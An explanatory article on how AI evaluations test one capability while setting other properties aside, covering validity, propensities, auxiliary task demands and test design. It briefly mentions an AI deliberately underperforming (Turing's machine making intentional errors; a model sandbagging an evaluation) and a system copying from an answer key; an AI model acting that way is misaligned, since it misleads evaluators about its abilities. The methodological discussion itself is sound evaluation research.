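# Evaluating one capability of an AI system while setting its other properties aside

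## What does it mean to test one capability and set the rest aside?

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system tasks, scores its answers and interprets the score. Most evaluations test one capability, such as skill at mathematics or at finding flaws in software. They leave out whether the system would use that skill unprompted, what safeguards surround it and how it performs at other work. Examiners have long tested people the same way; a French exam, for example, isn't expected to measure honesty. Testing AI this way needs more care because companies, investors and governments act on their interpretations of the scores.

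*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between measurements, evaluations and claims, which reports on AI often run together. Its example is a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. The 75% score is a measurement, a number obtained by applying an instrument, here a set of problems. An evaluation, in the paper's sense, interprets that number in context, for instance as proficiency at competition mathematics. "The system has human-level mathematical reasoning" is a claim, an assertion that draws on the evaluation but goes well beyond it.

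Even going from measurement to evaluation requires support. If the 20 problems are a random sample from a large set of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the system's true success rate runs from about 53% to 89%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

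A claim can go slightly or far beyond the test result cited for it. Suppose one person cites the 75% as evidence that the system can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and another cites it as evidence of expert-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues call accuracy on the textbook questions a criterion, meaning something that anyone can observe directly, in this case by setting the questions and counting the correct answers. They think the first inference is reasonable because, they say, olympiad problems often involve advanced undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That premise is debatable for a contest between school pupils, but anyone who doubts the inference can check it in an afternoon by giving the system the textbook questions.

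Expert reasoning cannot be checked this way. It is a construct, an abstract quality that evaluators can measure only through indicators, as they measure "mathematical reasoning" through problem sets and expert assessments. Human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and 20 olympiad problems reveal little about any of these. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), recorded both gold-medal performance on olympiad questions and failures at some seemingly simple tasks. To support the larger claim, an evaluator would have to show that olympiad scores correlate with other measures of reasoning and do not merely reflect something else, such as memorisation.

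Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score, so the same olympiad result can be valid evidence about textbook algebra but poor evidence about expertise. Salaudeen and colleagues take from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl the point that researchers validate an inference from a test, never the test itself. This point can support the use of narrow tests as well as count against it. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, a university could use them to make that prediction even if its staff disagreed about what "mathematical reasoning" is.

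### The thing under test and what it can do

To say what solved the 15 problems, we need to distinguish the model, the harness and the system. A model is the trained network without the software that runs it. The same model might be used in both a chat window and a programming tool. A harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, manages its memory and carries out its actions. For example, it might pass along each olympiad problem, run any code the model writes and return the output. The system is the model together with its harness, tools, settings and safeguards, which might include a calculator, a cap on the length of the model's working and a filter against dangerous requests.

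*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the "identity conditions" of the thing being tested, which include its name, version, architecture and parameters, from its "operational context", which includes tools, settings, computing budget and means of access. A report that gives only the model's name therefore leaves out part of what produced the score.

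A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions when it tries, such as solving olympiad problems with a fixed amount of computation. *Just aware enough*, a 2026 paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, cites Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires the system to succeed reliably, and adds that the success must not be a coincidence. One lucky guess at a multiple-choice question therefore doesn't demonstrate a capability. A system that has a capability can still fail to use it on occasion, so one careless slip doesn't disprove it.

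A propensity is what a system tends to do when it has several options. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts this with what a system can do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours workers of a certain age or gender. It can produce the best allocation when those factors are absent, but its bias leads to a worse one when they are present. A test of scheduling skill alone would miss this fault.

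The difference also shows in the mathematics. A standard model from psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, gives the probability of success on a task as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the test taker, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. Propensities do not work like this, because too much of a tendency can hurt as badly as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only within a band.

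Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. In experiments on six families of language models, the researchers predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone, so leaving propensity out may simplify an evaluation but makes its predictions less accurate.

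This vocabulary is not settled. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" to mean the set of tasks, while Salaudeen and colleagues use it to mean the interpretation of the result. It also uses "scaffold" for what others call a "harness". In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still inviting comments on how to define AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

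### Five ways to keep a property out of a result

An evaluator who wants the olympiad score to reflect mathematical ability has to account for everything else that could affect it. There are roughly five ways to handle another property: remove it, supply it, hold it fixed, average over it, or leave it unmeasured and say so. These categories are meant to help people read evaluation reports and are not an established taxonomy. A single test often combines several of these methods, and some techniques fit more than one category.

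Removal is the most direct method. A system that met the 20 problems during training may score well from memory, so the evaluator writes new ones and keeps them secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST launched a programme in July 2026 that scores models on data their developers cannot see. Evaluators of dangerous skills may likewise switch off a system's safeguards so that refusals are not mistaken for inability. Removal can also take away too much. Bean and colleagues point out that calculator-free exams use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A score on such an exam is a poor guide to performance with larger numbers.

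The evaluator can instead supply the knowledge or tools that the test isn't meant to measure. A test that isn't about arithmetic can give every system a calculator, and a test of legal reasoning can include the statute so that a system that doesn't remember the law can still try to apply it. Bean and colleagues note that in tests of common sense, it is hard to tell a failure of reasoning from a gap in knowledge. Supplying the knowledge helps separate the two. The result still depends partly on other abilities, since the system must read the statute correctly or operate the calculator.

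Holding a property fixed makes systems easier to compare. If two systems receive the same problems, instructions and time limit, those conditions cannot explain a difference in their scores. NAAIMES says that grading should always be the same for every system, but it is less strict about prompts, the instructions a model receives. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then poor evidence of what it could do. Identical prompts are right for comparing how systems respond to one set of instructions, but they may be quite wrong for finding the best that a single system can do.

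Other influences vary too much to hold constant, so evaluators average over them. A language model can give different answers to the same question, even when its randomness setting is zero, so NAAIMES recommends several attempts at each item. An evaluator might also word each problem in several ways, because small changes in phrasing can alter the answer. But an average doesn't show how much the results vary, which matters to someone who needs a dependable assistant. On a test of 20 problems, a score of 75% could come from a system that always solves the same 15 and never the other five, or from one that solves each problem three times in four.

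Finally, the evaluator can leave a property unexamined and say so. An olympiad report might state that nobody examined whether the system would copy from an answer key within its reach. Similarly, NAAIMES lists safeguard testing, propensity evaluations and studies of how much AI helps human users as outside the scope of its guidance. Such a statement warns readers but doesn't correct the score, so the 75% is still inflated if the system copied from the key.

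### Turing's typed conversation

The best-known early design of this sort, which relied on removal, is the imitation game that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one that an experiment could answer. In the game, an interrogator questions two unseen parties and tries to identify them. Turing first describes it with a man and a woman, then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often. In terms that AI researchers borrowed much later, he replaced a construct, thinking, with a criterion, how often the interrogator goes wrong. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

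In Turing's test, the witnesses answer in typed text, ideally over a teleprinter, or through an intermediary who repeats their words. Turing wanted to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw no sense in penalising a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The test therefore excludes appearance, touch and voice, as well as physical prowess, since witnesses may boast of strength or heroism but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

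Turing's test separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, but not from each other. His sample questions include requests for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess move, and he counted this breadth as a merit. But the interrogator gives a single verdict, which combines knowledge, arithmetic, chess and command of language with skill at passing for human. If a machine failed, nobody could tell from the verdict alone which of these it lacked.

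The game also did not separate ability from inclination. Turing answered the objection that flawless arithmetic would give a machine away by saying that a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes. His sample exchange includes this kind of mistake. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A reader of the transcript cannot tell whether the respondent was unable to add correctly or chose not to.

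Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to the machine, which might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. Success would therefore be stronger evidence that a machine thinks than failure would be that it doesn't, because the machine has to imitate a person as well as think. Researchers now call this kind of extra requirement an auxiliary demand.

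### Why evaluators accept partial tests, and what can go wrong

The most obvious reason to test one capability alone is limited resources. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective but recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Results are also easier to compare, since two laboratories can run the same 20 problems far more easily than they can reproduce a month of office work. Often the evaluation also informs a particular decision. An agency that wants to know whether a model could help criminals break into computers needs to measure that skill but not unrelated ones, such as writing poetry. An undated NIST draft expresses doubt that any single meaningful measure of all AI is possible, which leaves evaluators to work where the need is greatest.

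The choice is harder for general-purpose systems. When NIST began evaluating automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s, the task on the test closely resembled the task in use. A language model has no such fixed task. *Just aware enough* repeats the AI researcher Hernández-Orallo's argument that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and general ones on abilities. That is sensible, but abilities are constructs, so every such test requires the same long inference as the olympiad example.

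Some evaluators prefer to widen what they study. NIST (2024) ran a pilot programme on language models and planned it around the combined system of models and people rather than the model and its performance. It argued that tests with fixed correct answers could not assess harms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) keeps capability tests but holds that the likelihood of harm also depends on a system's propensity to use its capabilities. The olympiad score is still useful under both positions, but they limit the decisions it can support by itself.

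A partial test can fail to isolate the ability it is meant to measure. In the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 61.2% of the phenomena tested combined several abilities, and 21.1% of the benchmarks required at least some answers in a structured format that can itself be difficult for a model. A system might solve an olympiad problem but lose the mark because it put the answer in the wrong field. Only work on the test itself, such as scoring the formatting skill separately, can show how often that happens. Of the articles reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

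The other danger is that readers may conclude too much from a sound result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, proposes asking what the claim is, what the evaluators tested, and whether the two match. In its example, high accuracy on arithmetic may justify using a model as a calculator, but it is very little evidence that the model is intelligent, and a more accurate arithmetic test would not strengthen that evidence.

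## Does failing a test show that the ability is missing?

A low score can mislead as badly as a high one. A system that misses an olympiad problem may lack the mathematical ability, but it may also have misread the instructions or run out of space to work through the problem. Linguists and psychologists, who met this problem long before AI researchers did, distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity someone has, from performance, what that person does on a particular occasion.

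The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. These speakers know the grammar, but limits on memory and attention interfere with their use of it. English speakers who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, lack the knowledge. Failure alone doesn't show whether someone lacks the knowledge or has it but couldn't use it.

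Psychologists can check whether a failure reflects a missing ability by changing the test to remove other obstacles. Babies who drop their toys may not understand gravity, or they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants stared longer at the floating ones, apparently because they expected them to fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract.

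Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. The first is to give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it a dog, even though people don't notice the changes. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people, at least at a brief glance. The second is to give people the machine's limits. A classifier that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" has to choose from a fixed list, and people who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. The third is to fit the task to each party. In one study, researchers used a classifier's own results to choose which picture fragments to test it on. Its accuracy then dropped suddenly below a certain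 fragment size, a pattern that earlier work had found only in people.

### What it would mean for a model to try

Competence is hard to observe, so a usable definition of capability has to connect it to something an evaluator can test. Harding and Sharadin propose in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. They reach this definition by showing what is wrong with simpler ones.

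The simplest test is to ask one question and check the answer, but the model could be right by luck. Asking many questions deals with that, though a model that fails them all under one prompt may pass under another. We might therefore say that a model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most machine-learning researchers hold this view, and they find it too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added anything. Similarly, a prompt that contained the answers to a whole test would produce reliable success without the model using the capability being tested.

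The condition "when it tried" is meant to deal with both errors. It excludes failures when the model wasn't trying, and successes when it was doing something else that happened to give the right answer.

It is hard to say what "trying" means for a model. In people it involves an intention, but Harding and Sharadin assume that current models are not agents, so they need a sense of the word that doesn't depend on intentions. They regard making the proposal precise for machine learning as their main contribution. Evaluators still have to recognise when a model is trying, and instructing it to do a task doesn't guarantee that it will. A model trained only to continue text may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question. A model might also underperform deliberately. In practice, evaluators vary the prompt, the worked examples and the way they draw answers from the model, and treat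 the best result as the closest they can get to a real attempt. They can't test every prompt, so a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed under the conditions they tested.

### Hu and Frank's experiments on small models

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as imitating a person in Turing's game. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic test more difficult, but turning the sums into stories adds an auxiliary demand, reading. Developmental psychologists have found that such demands can hide what young children know. Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether they hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

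The researchers tested 13 openly available models from five families. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and none had received further training to follow instructions. They measured four abilities, each with a high-demand and a low-demand method.

| Ability | High-demand method | Low-demand method | Did the gap shrink in larger models? |
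|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning: completing a grid of digits that follows a pattern | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Reflective reasoning: resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer | No significant effect |
| Word prediction: finding the last word of a passage | Find the word's probability after a question asking what comes next | Find its probability directly after the passage | Yes (p = 0.005) |
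| Grammar: picking the grammatical sentence of two | Choose "1" or "2" in reply to a question | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences | Yes (p = 0.0461) |

The low-demand methods work because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and researchers with full access can read these probabilities directly. To test grammar, they compared the probability of "Rachelle had bought that chair" with that of the same sentence ending in "chairs". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability, without having to understand a question about grammar. In the high-demand version, the researchers showed the model both sentences and asked which was more correct. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

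Models generally did better with the low-demand method. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods as a difference in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of success. If a model scored 80% with one method and 50% with the other, its odds would be 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the gap would be ln 4, or about 1.39. For word prediction, they used the difference in log probability. The gap varied from model to model but tended to be smaller in larger models.

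The trend had exceptions. In the Pythia family, the gap hardly changed with size on either reasoning task. On grammar, it was fairly flat for Pythia and another family, OLMo, and these models scored little better than chance when they had to answer the question. The overall grammar result is only just significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also used a single wording for each high-demand question in the two language tasks.

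In one item testing reflective reasoning, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right one is $1.50. On such items, the larger models gave much more probability to tempting answers than to right ones. The small models gave slightly more to the right answers, but their better score on this comparison didn't mean better reasoning, because they gave still more probability to answers that were neither right nor tempting.

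The researchers also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training. On both tasks, the model performed well earlier in training when tested with the low-demand method, and the difference between the methods again depended significantly on the amount of training. Someone using only the high-demand method would have concluded that these abilities appeared later than they did.

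The two methods may measure different abilities. Many students who recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice exam couldn't have written it themselves, and we wouldn't usually call writing an irrelevant obstacle. Hu and Frank acknowledge that choosing among options requires less exact probabilities than producing an answer. Their case is strongest for grammar, because answering a question about two sentences is clearly different from being sensitive to their grammar. It is weaker for the digit grids, especially if the user needs a model that can complete the grid unaided. They also cite a study by West and colleagues in which models were worse at choosing answers than at producing them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately tempting.

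### Do stronger models show the same pattern?

Hu and Frank could not test commercial models that didn't provide these probabilities, so their results cover only small and medium-sized open models from 2024 or earlier. Later work supports their general point more clearly than their finding about size. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) still advise that one failed test doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Their example is a model without instruction training that cannot reply in the required format when asked what a character in a story wrongly believes. The probabilities it gives to possible continuations may still show that it keeps track of the belief.

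Stronger models are also sensitive to conditions that seem irrelevant to the task. Van Duijn and colleagues report work by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely English sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better, though their accuracy still depended on how likely the message was. These findings suggest that a test's incidental features still affect scores as models improve. They don't show whether the gap between high-demand and low-demand methods keeps shrinking, because nobody in these studies compared the two methods across model sizes.

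### Millière and Rathkopf on unfair failures

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Critics readily suggest that a language model succeeded without competence, but they rarely consider that a model that fails may have the competence anyway. Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect auxiliary oversight, and they describe three kinds of factor that critics overlook in this way.

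Demands like those in Hu and Frank's grammar questions are the most familiar kind, but a model can also fail because it has too little computation at the time of the test. A model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps. Geiping and colleagues used an experimental model that repeats its internal calculations before producing a word, and they could vary the number of repetitions. The test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

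Whether this should count as hidden ability depends on the claim being made. The early failure shows that the model couldn't solve the problem with that little computation, but it may still be able to solve it with more.

Finally, interference inside a network can hide an ability it has. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers.

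Comparisons with people can also be unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on sentences in which a verb must agree with a distant subject across nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. The original result accurately described how each group performed, but it was poor evidence that people had a grammatical ability that the models lacked. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, so people need to be tested too.

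Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's success merely because its method differs from a human's. If a network has learned a general procedure for addition, they say, it can add, even if no person adds that way. A table of memorised sums would not count as being able to add, because it couldn't handle new sums.

### When the excuse can be tested

If evaluators accept every excuse for a failed test, no failure can count as evidence that a model lacks the ability, because they can always blame something else, such as the prompt, the format or the time limit. Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions for judging these excuses. The test demand being blamed must actually lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question.

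The second condition rules out some excuses for failure. When GPT-4 failed to decode a cipher because the message was an unlikely sentence, it is more natural to conclude that its ability was partial than that the sentence placed an extra demand on it. A person who can decode a cipher can also decode surprising messages, which are usually the ones worth decoding.

A dispute about letter puzzles is harder to settle. In these puzzles, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such analogies. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models do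 badly without a tool such as a counting program. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions, but can look back at the shuffled alphabet as they do.

An evaluator can test this reply. If counting is the obstacle, scores should recover when the model receives a counting tool or a numbered list of the letters. The same model should also struggle to count positions in a shuffled alphabet when no analogy is involved. If it counts well and still fails the puzzles, the reply is wrong. To check that the help doesn't solve the analogy itself, the evaluator should also give it to a system known to be poor at analogies, whose score should hardly change. The evaluator should name the obstacle and the expected result beforehand, because otherwise someone can answer a failed prediction with a new excuse.

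Some failures remain after other explanations are ruled out. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. According to Firestone, sharper human eyesight couldn't explain the difference, and neither could the response options, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. He concluded that these networks really did differ from people in this respect, much as Nim's failure with grammar suggested a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

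Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure is to look inside the model. Researchers might find, for example, that a network computes the right answer but a second process then overrides it. To confirm that the override caused the failure, they would have to suppress the second process and check that the right answer comes out, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

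### How much a failure should change our minds

Probability gives a way to say how much a single result is worth. Suppose that a model with some ability passes a test only 50% of the time because the answer format gives it trouble, and that a model without the ability passes 5% of the time by luck. By Bayes' rule, we update the odds that a model has the ability by multiplying them by

P(result if able) / P(result if unable).

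A pass is 10 times as likely if the system has the ability as if it lacks it (0.50 / 0.05), while a failure is about 0.53 times as likely (0.50 / 0.95). Someone who starts with even odds should be about 91% confident that the system has the ability after a pass, and still about 34% confident after a failure. A failure is therefore evidence against the ability, but much weaker evidence than a pass is for it.

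This asymmetry depends only on the two pass rates. The other rows below, whose figures are also invented, show how it changes with the test.

| Test | Able model passes | Unable model passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward answer format | 50% | 5% | 10 | 0.53 |
| Format trouble removed | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
| Choice between two answers | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
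| Answers memorised | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

Once the evaluator fixes the format problem, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. Removing an auxiliary demand therefore makes failures far more informative. Offering two answers to choose from also removes the format problem, but it lets a model without the ability pass half the time by guessing. A single failure is then stronger evidence than a single pass, the opposite of the original test. Such low-demand tests need many items before success is good evidence of the ability.

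Repeating a test with an awkward format may help less than expected. If the format makes an able model fail at random, five failures in a row lower a 50% estimate that the model has the ability to about 4%. But if half of all able models can never handle the format, the later failures add almost no evidence to the first, because the same obstacle would cause all of them.

Memorisation also breaks the asymmetry, by raising the pass rate of models that lack the ability. In the last row, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about whether a model has the ability. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that test questions seem to get into training data fairly often, and that a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions if it hasn't seen the exact one. Shortcuts have the same effect. Harding and Sharadin describe how BERT,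 an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When McCoy and colleagues wrote examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

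## How can a test be built so that one ability decides the score?

Even without memorised answers or shortcuts, most test items require several abilities at once. For example, a reasoning test might set its problems in long passages, so that a system must both read the passage and reason correctly to solve an item. If it has a 50% chance of reading correctly and an independent 90% chance of reasoning correctly, it will solve 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the items.

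An evaluator who sees only the 45% learns little about the system's reasoning, because a system that read well (0.9) and reasoned poorly (0.5) would get the same score. The first system's score on this reasoning test is limited mostly by its reading, since perfect reading would double the score to 90%, while perfect reasoning would raise it by only five points, to 50%.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state how they think abilities combine to produce an answer. In one model they borrow from educational testing, each item requires a set of skills, and a test taker either has or lacks each one. Someone with all the required skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. Someone who lacks even one answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

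Their example is the sum 3 + 4 − 1, which requires both addition and subtraction. Suppose s is 0.1 and g is 0.2. A system that can add but not subtract has a 20% chance of answering correctly, the same as a system that can do neither. Adding more items of this kind would not distinguish the two systems, but adding a few items that require only addition would, because the first system would get about 90% of them right and the second about 20%.

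Sometimes any one of several skills is enough to solve a problem, such as algebra or a careful drawing, so a success doesn't show which skill the system used. Jo and Wilson complain that evaluators rarely say which of these models they assume. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, where a single question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning.

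### Writing items that isolate one demand

One remedy is to write pairs of questions that differ in only one required ability. In the reading example, each passage could come with a second question that asks only for a fact stated in the passage. If the system answers 50% of these questions and 45% of the reasoning questions correctly, dividing 45 by 50 gives 0.9, its chance of reasoning correctly.

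This estimate can be very imprecise, however. With 100 questions of each kind on different passages, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points. Asking both kinds of question about the same 100 passages can reduce it. If misreading a passage makes both answers wrong, the evaluator can ignore the 50 misread passages and count 45 correct answers on the other 50, which cuts the margin to about 8 points. If the evaluator rewrites the passages so simply that the system always understands them, all 100 reasoning questions count and the margin falls to about 6 points. Making an unwanted demand easy is therefore better than correcting for it afterwards.

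Supplying background knowledge, such as the statute in a test of legal reasoning, also makes a demand easier to meet, but only if the system is better at reading the material than at recalling it. The evaluator can check whether supplying the statute helps by running the test with and without it.

To learn how much memory contributed to an earlier score, the evaluator needs new items that are as hard as the old ones, such as published problems with the names and numbers changed but the same method of solution. If a system solves 90% of the originals and only 70% of the altered ones, familiarity with the originals probably explains much of the gap.

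Open answers, where the system has no options to choose from, deal with guessing. On questions with four options, a system that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score

k + (1 − k) / 4.

A score of 70% then gives k = 0.6, so the system knew about 60% of the answers and guessed another 10% correctly. But if it could always rule out two wrong options, half its guesses would succeed, and the same 70% would mean it knew only 40% of the answers. Open-ended questions make this correction unnecessary, but the system then has to express its answer and someone has to grade it.

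Test designers can also make items harder by bundling easy tasks together. Suppose a system gets 95% of simple sums right, and each item contains ten such sums that must all be correct. If the errors are independent, the system will pass about 60% of the items (0.95¹⁰). Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call this amalgamation and warn that it makes abilities look weaker than they are, since no single sum has become harder. It also exaggerates differences between systems, because one that gets 99% of the sums right would pass about 90% of the items. The 60% is useful to someone who needs ten correct sums in a row, but marking each sum separately is a better way to measure arithmetic.

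### Comparing a test with other tests

Evaluators also compare a test's results with those of other tests, because even a carefully written test may not isolate one ability. Convergent validity is how closely the results agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity is how much they differ from those of tests of other abilities.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* illustrates the first with MATH and FrontierMath, two sets of mathematics problems. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should do better than average on the other. But if the same models also did better than average in history and translation, the scores might reflect only how good each model is overall, and their agreement would not be evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

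In 1959, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed checking both kinds of validity together by measuring several abilities with several methods. An evaluator could test many models on reasoning and on history, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and see how strongly the results correlate. The table gives invented correlations for two versions of such a study.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Study A | Study B |
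|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning and open reasoning | Ability | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning and multiple-choice history | Format | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning and open history | Neither | 0.35 | 0.30 |

In Study A, tests of the same ability give similar results even when their formats differ. In Study B, a model's score on multiple-choice reasoning questions predicts its score on multiple-choice history questions better than it predicts its score on open-ended reasoning questions. The multiple-choice reasoning test therefore seems to measure skill at multiple choice more than reasoning.

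*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 existing benchmarks. It assigns a concept to each benchmark, ranks models on each one and calculates the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. It then compares the average correlation between benchmarks that share a concept with the average between benchmarks that don't. This is fairer than expecting unrelated tests to have no correlation, because a better model tends to do better on most benchmarks.

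A low correlation can also result from noise. Salaudeen and colleagues list measurement error among the risks to convergent validity. Suppose two short tests measure the same ability, but random error accounts for 40% of the variation in each set of scores. The tests will correlate at only about 0.6, and an evaluator who ignored the noise might wrongly conclude that they measured different things.

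Correlations also depend on which models the researchers include. Zhou and colleagues point to two studies that looked for the abilities underlying models' benchmark scores. One found three abilities, and the other, published some months later with different models, found one. Adding models to a study can change what a test appears to measure, even if the test stays the same.

### Scoring what each item demands

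Zhou and colleagues avoid this dependence by examining the items and testing one model at a time. They describe each item by how much of each ability it requires, then use a model's successes and failures to estimate how much of each ability the model has.

They wrote 18 rubrics, or scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover extraneous factors, which make an item harder without requiring more of any of these abilities. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the item or something similar has already appeared in books or online. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need, so it detects bundling. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

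Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+ (very high demand). In a classic psychological puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, the researchers used the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L, or about one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

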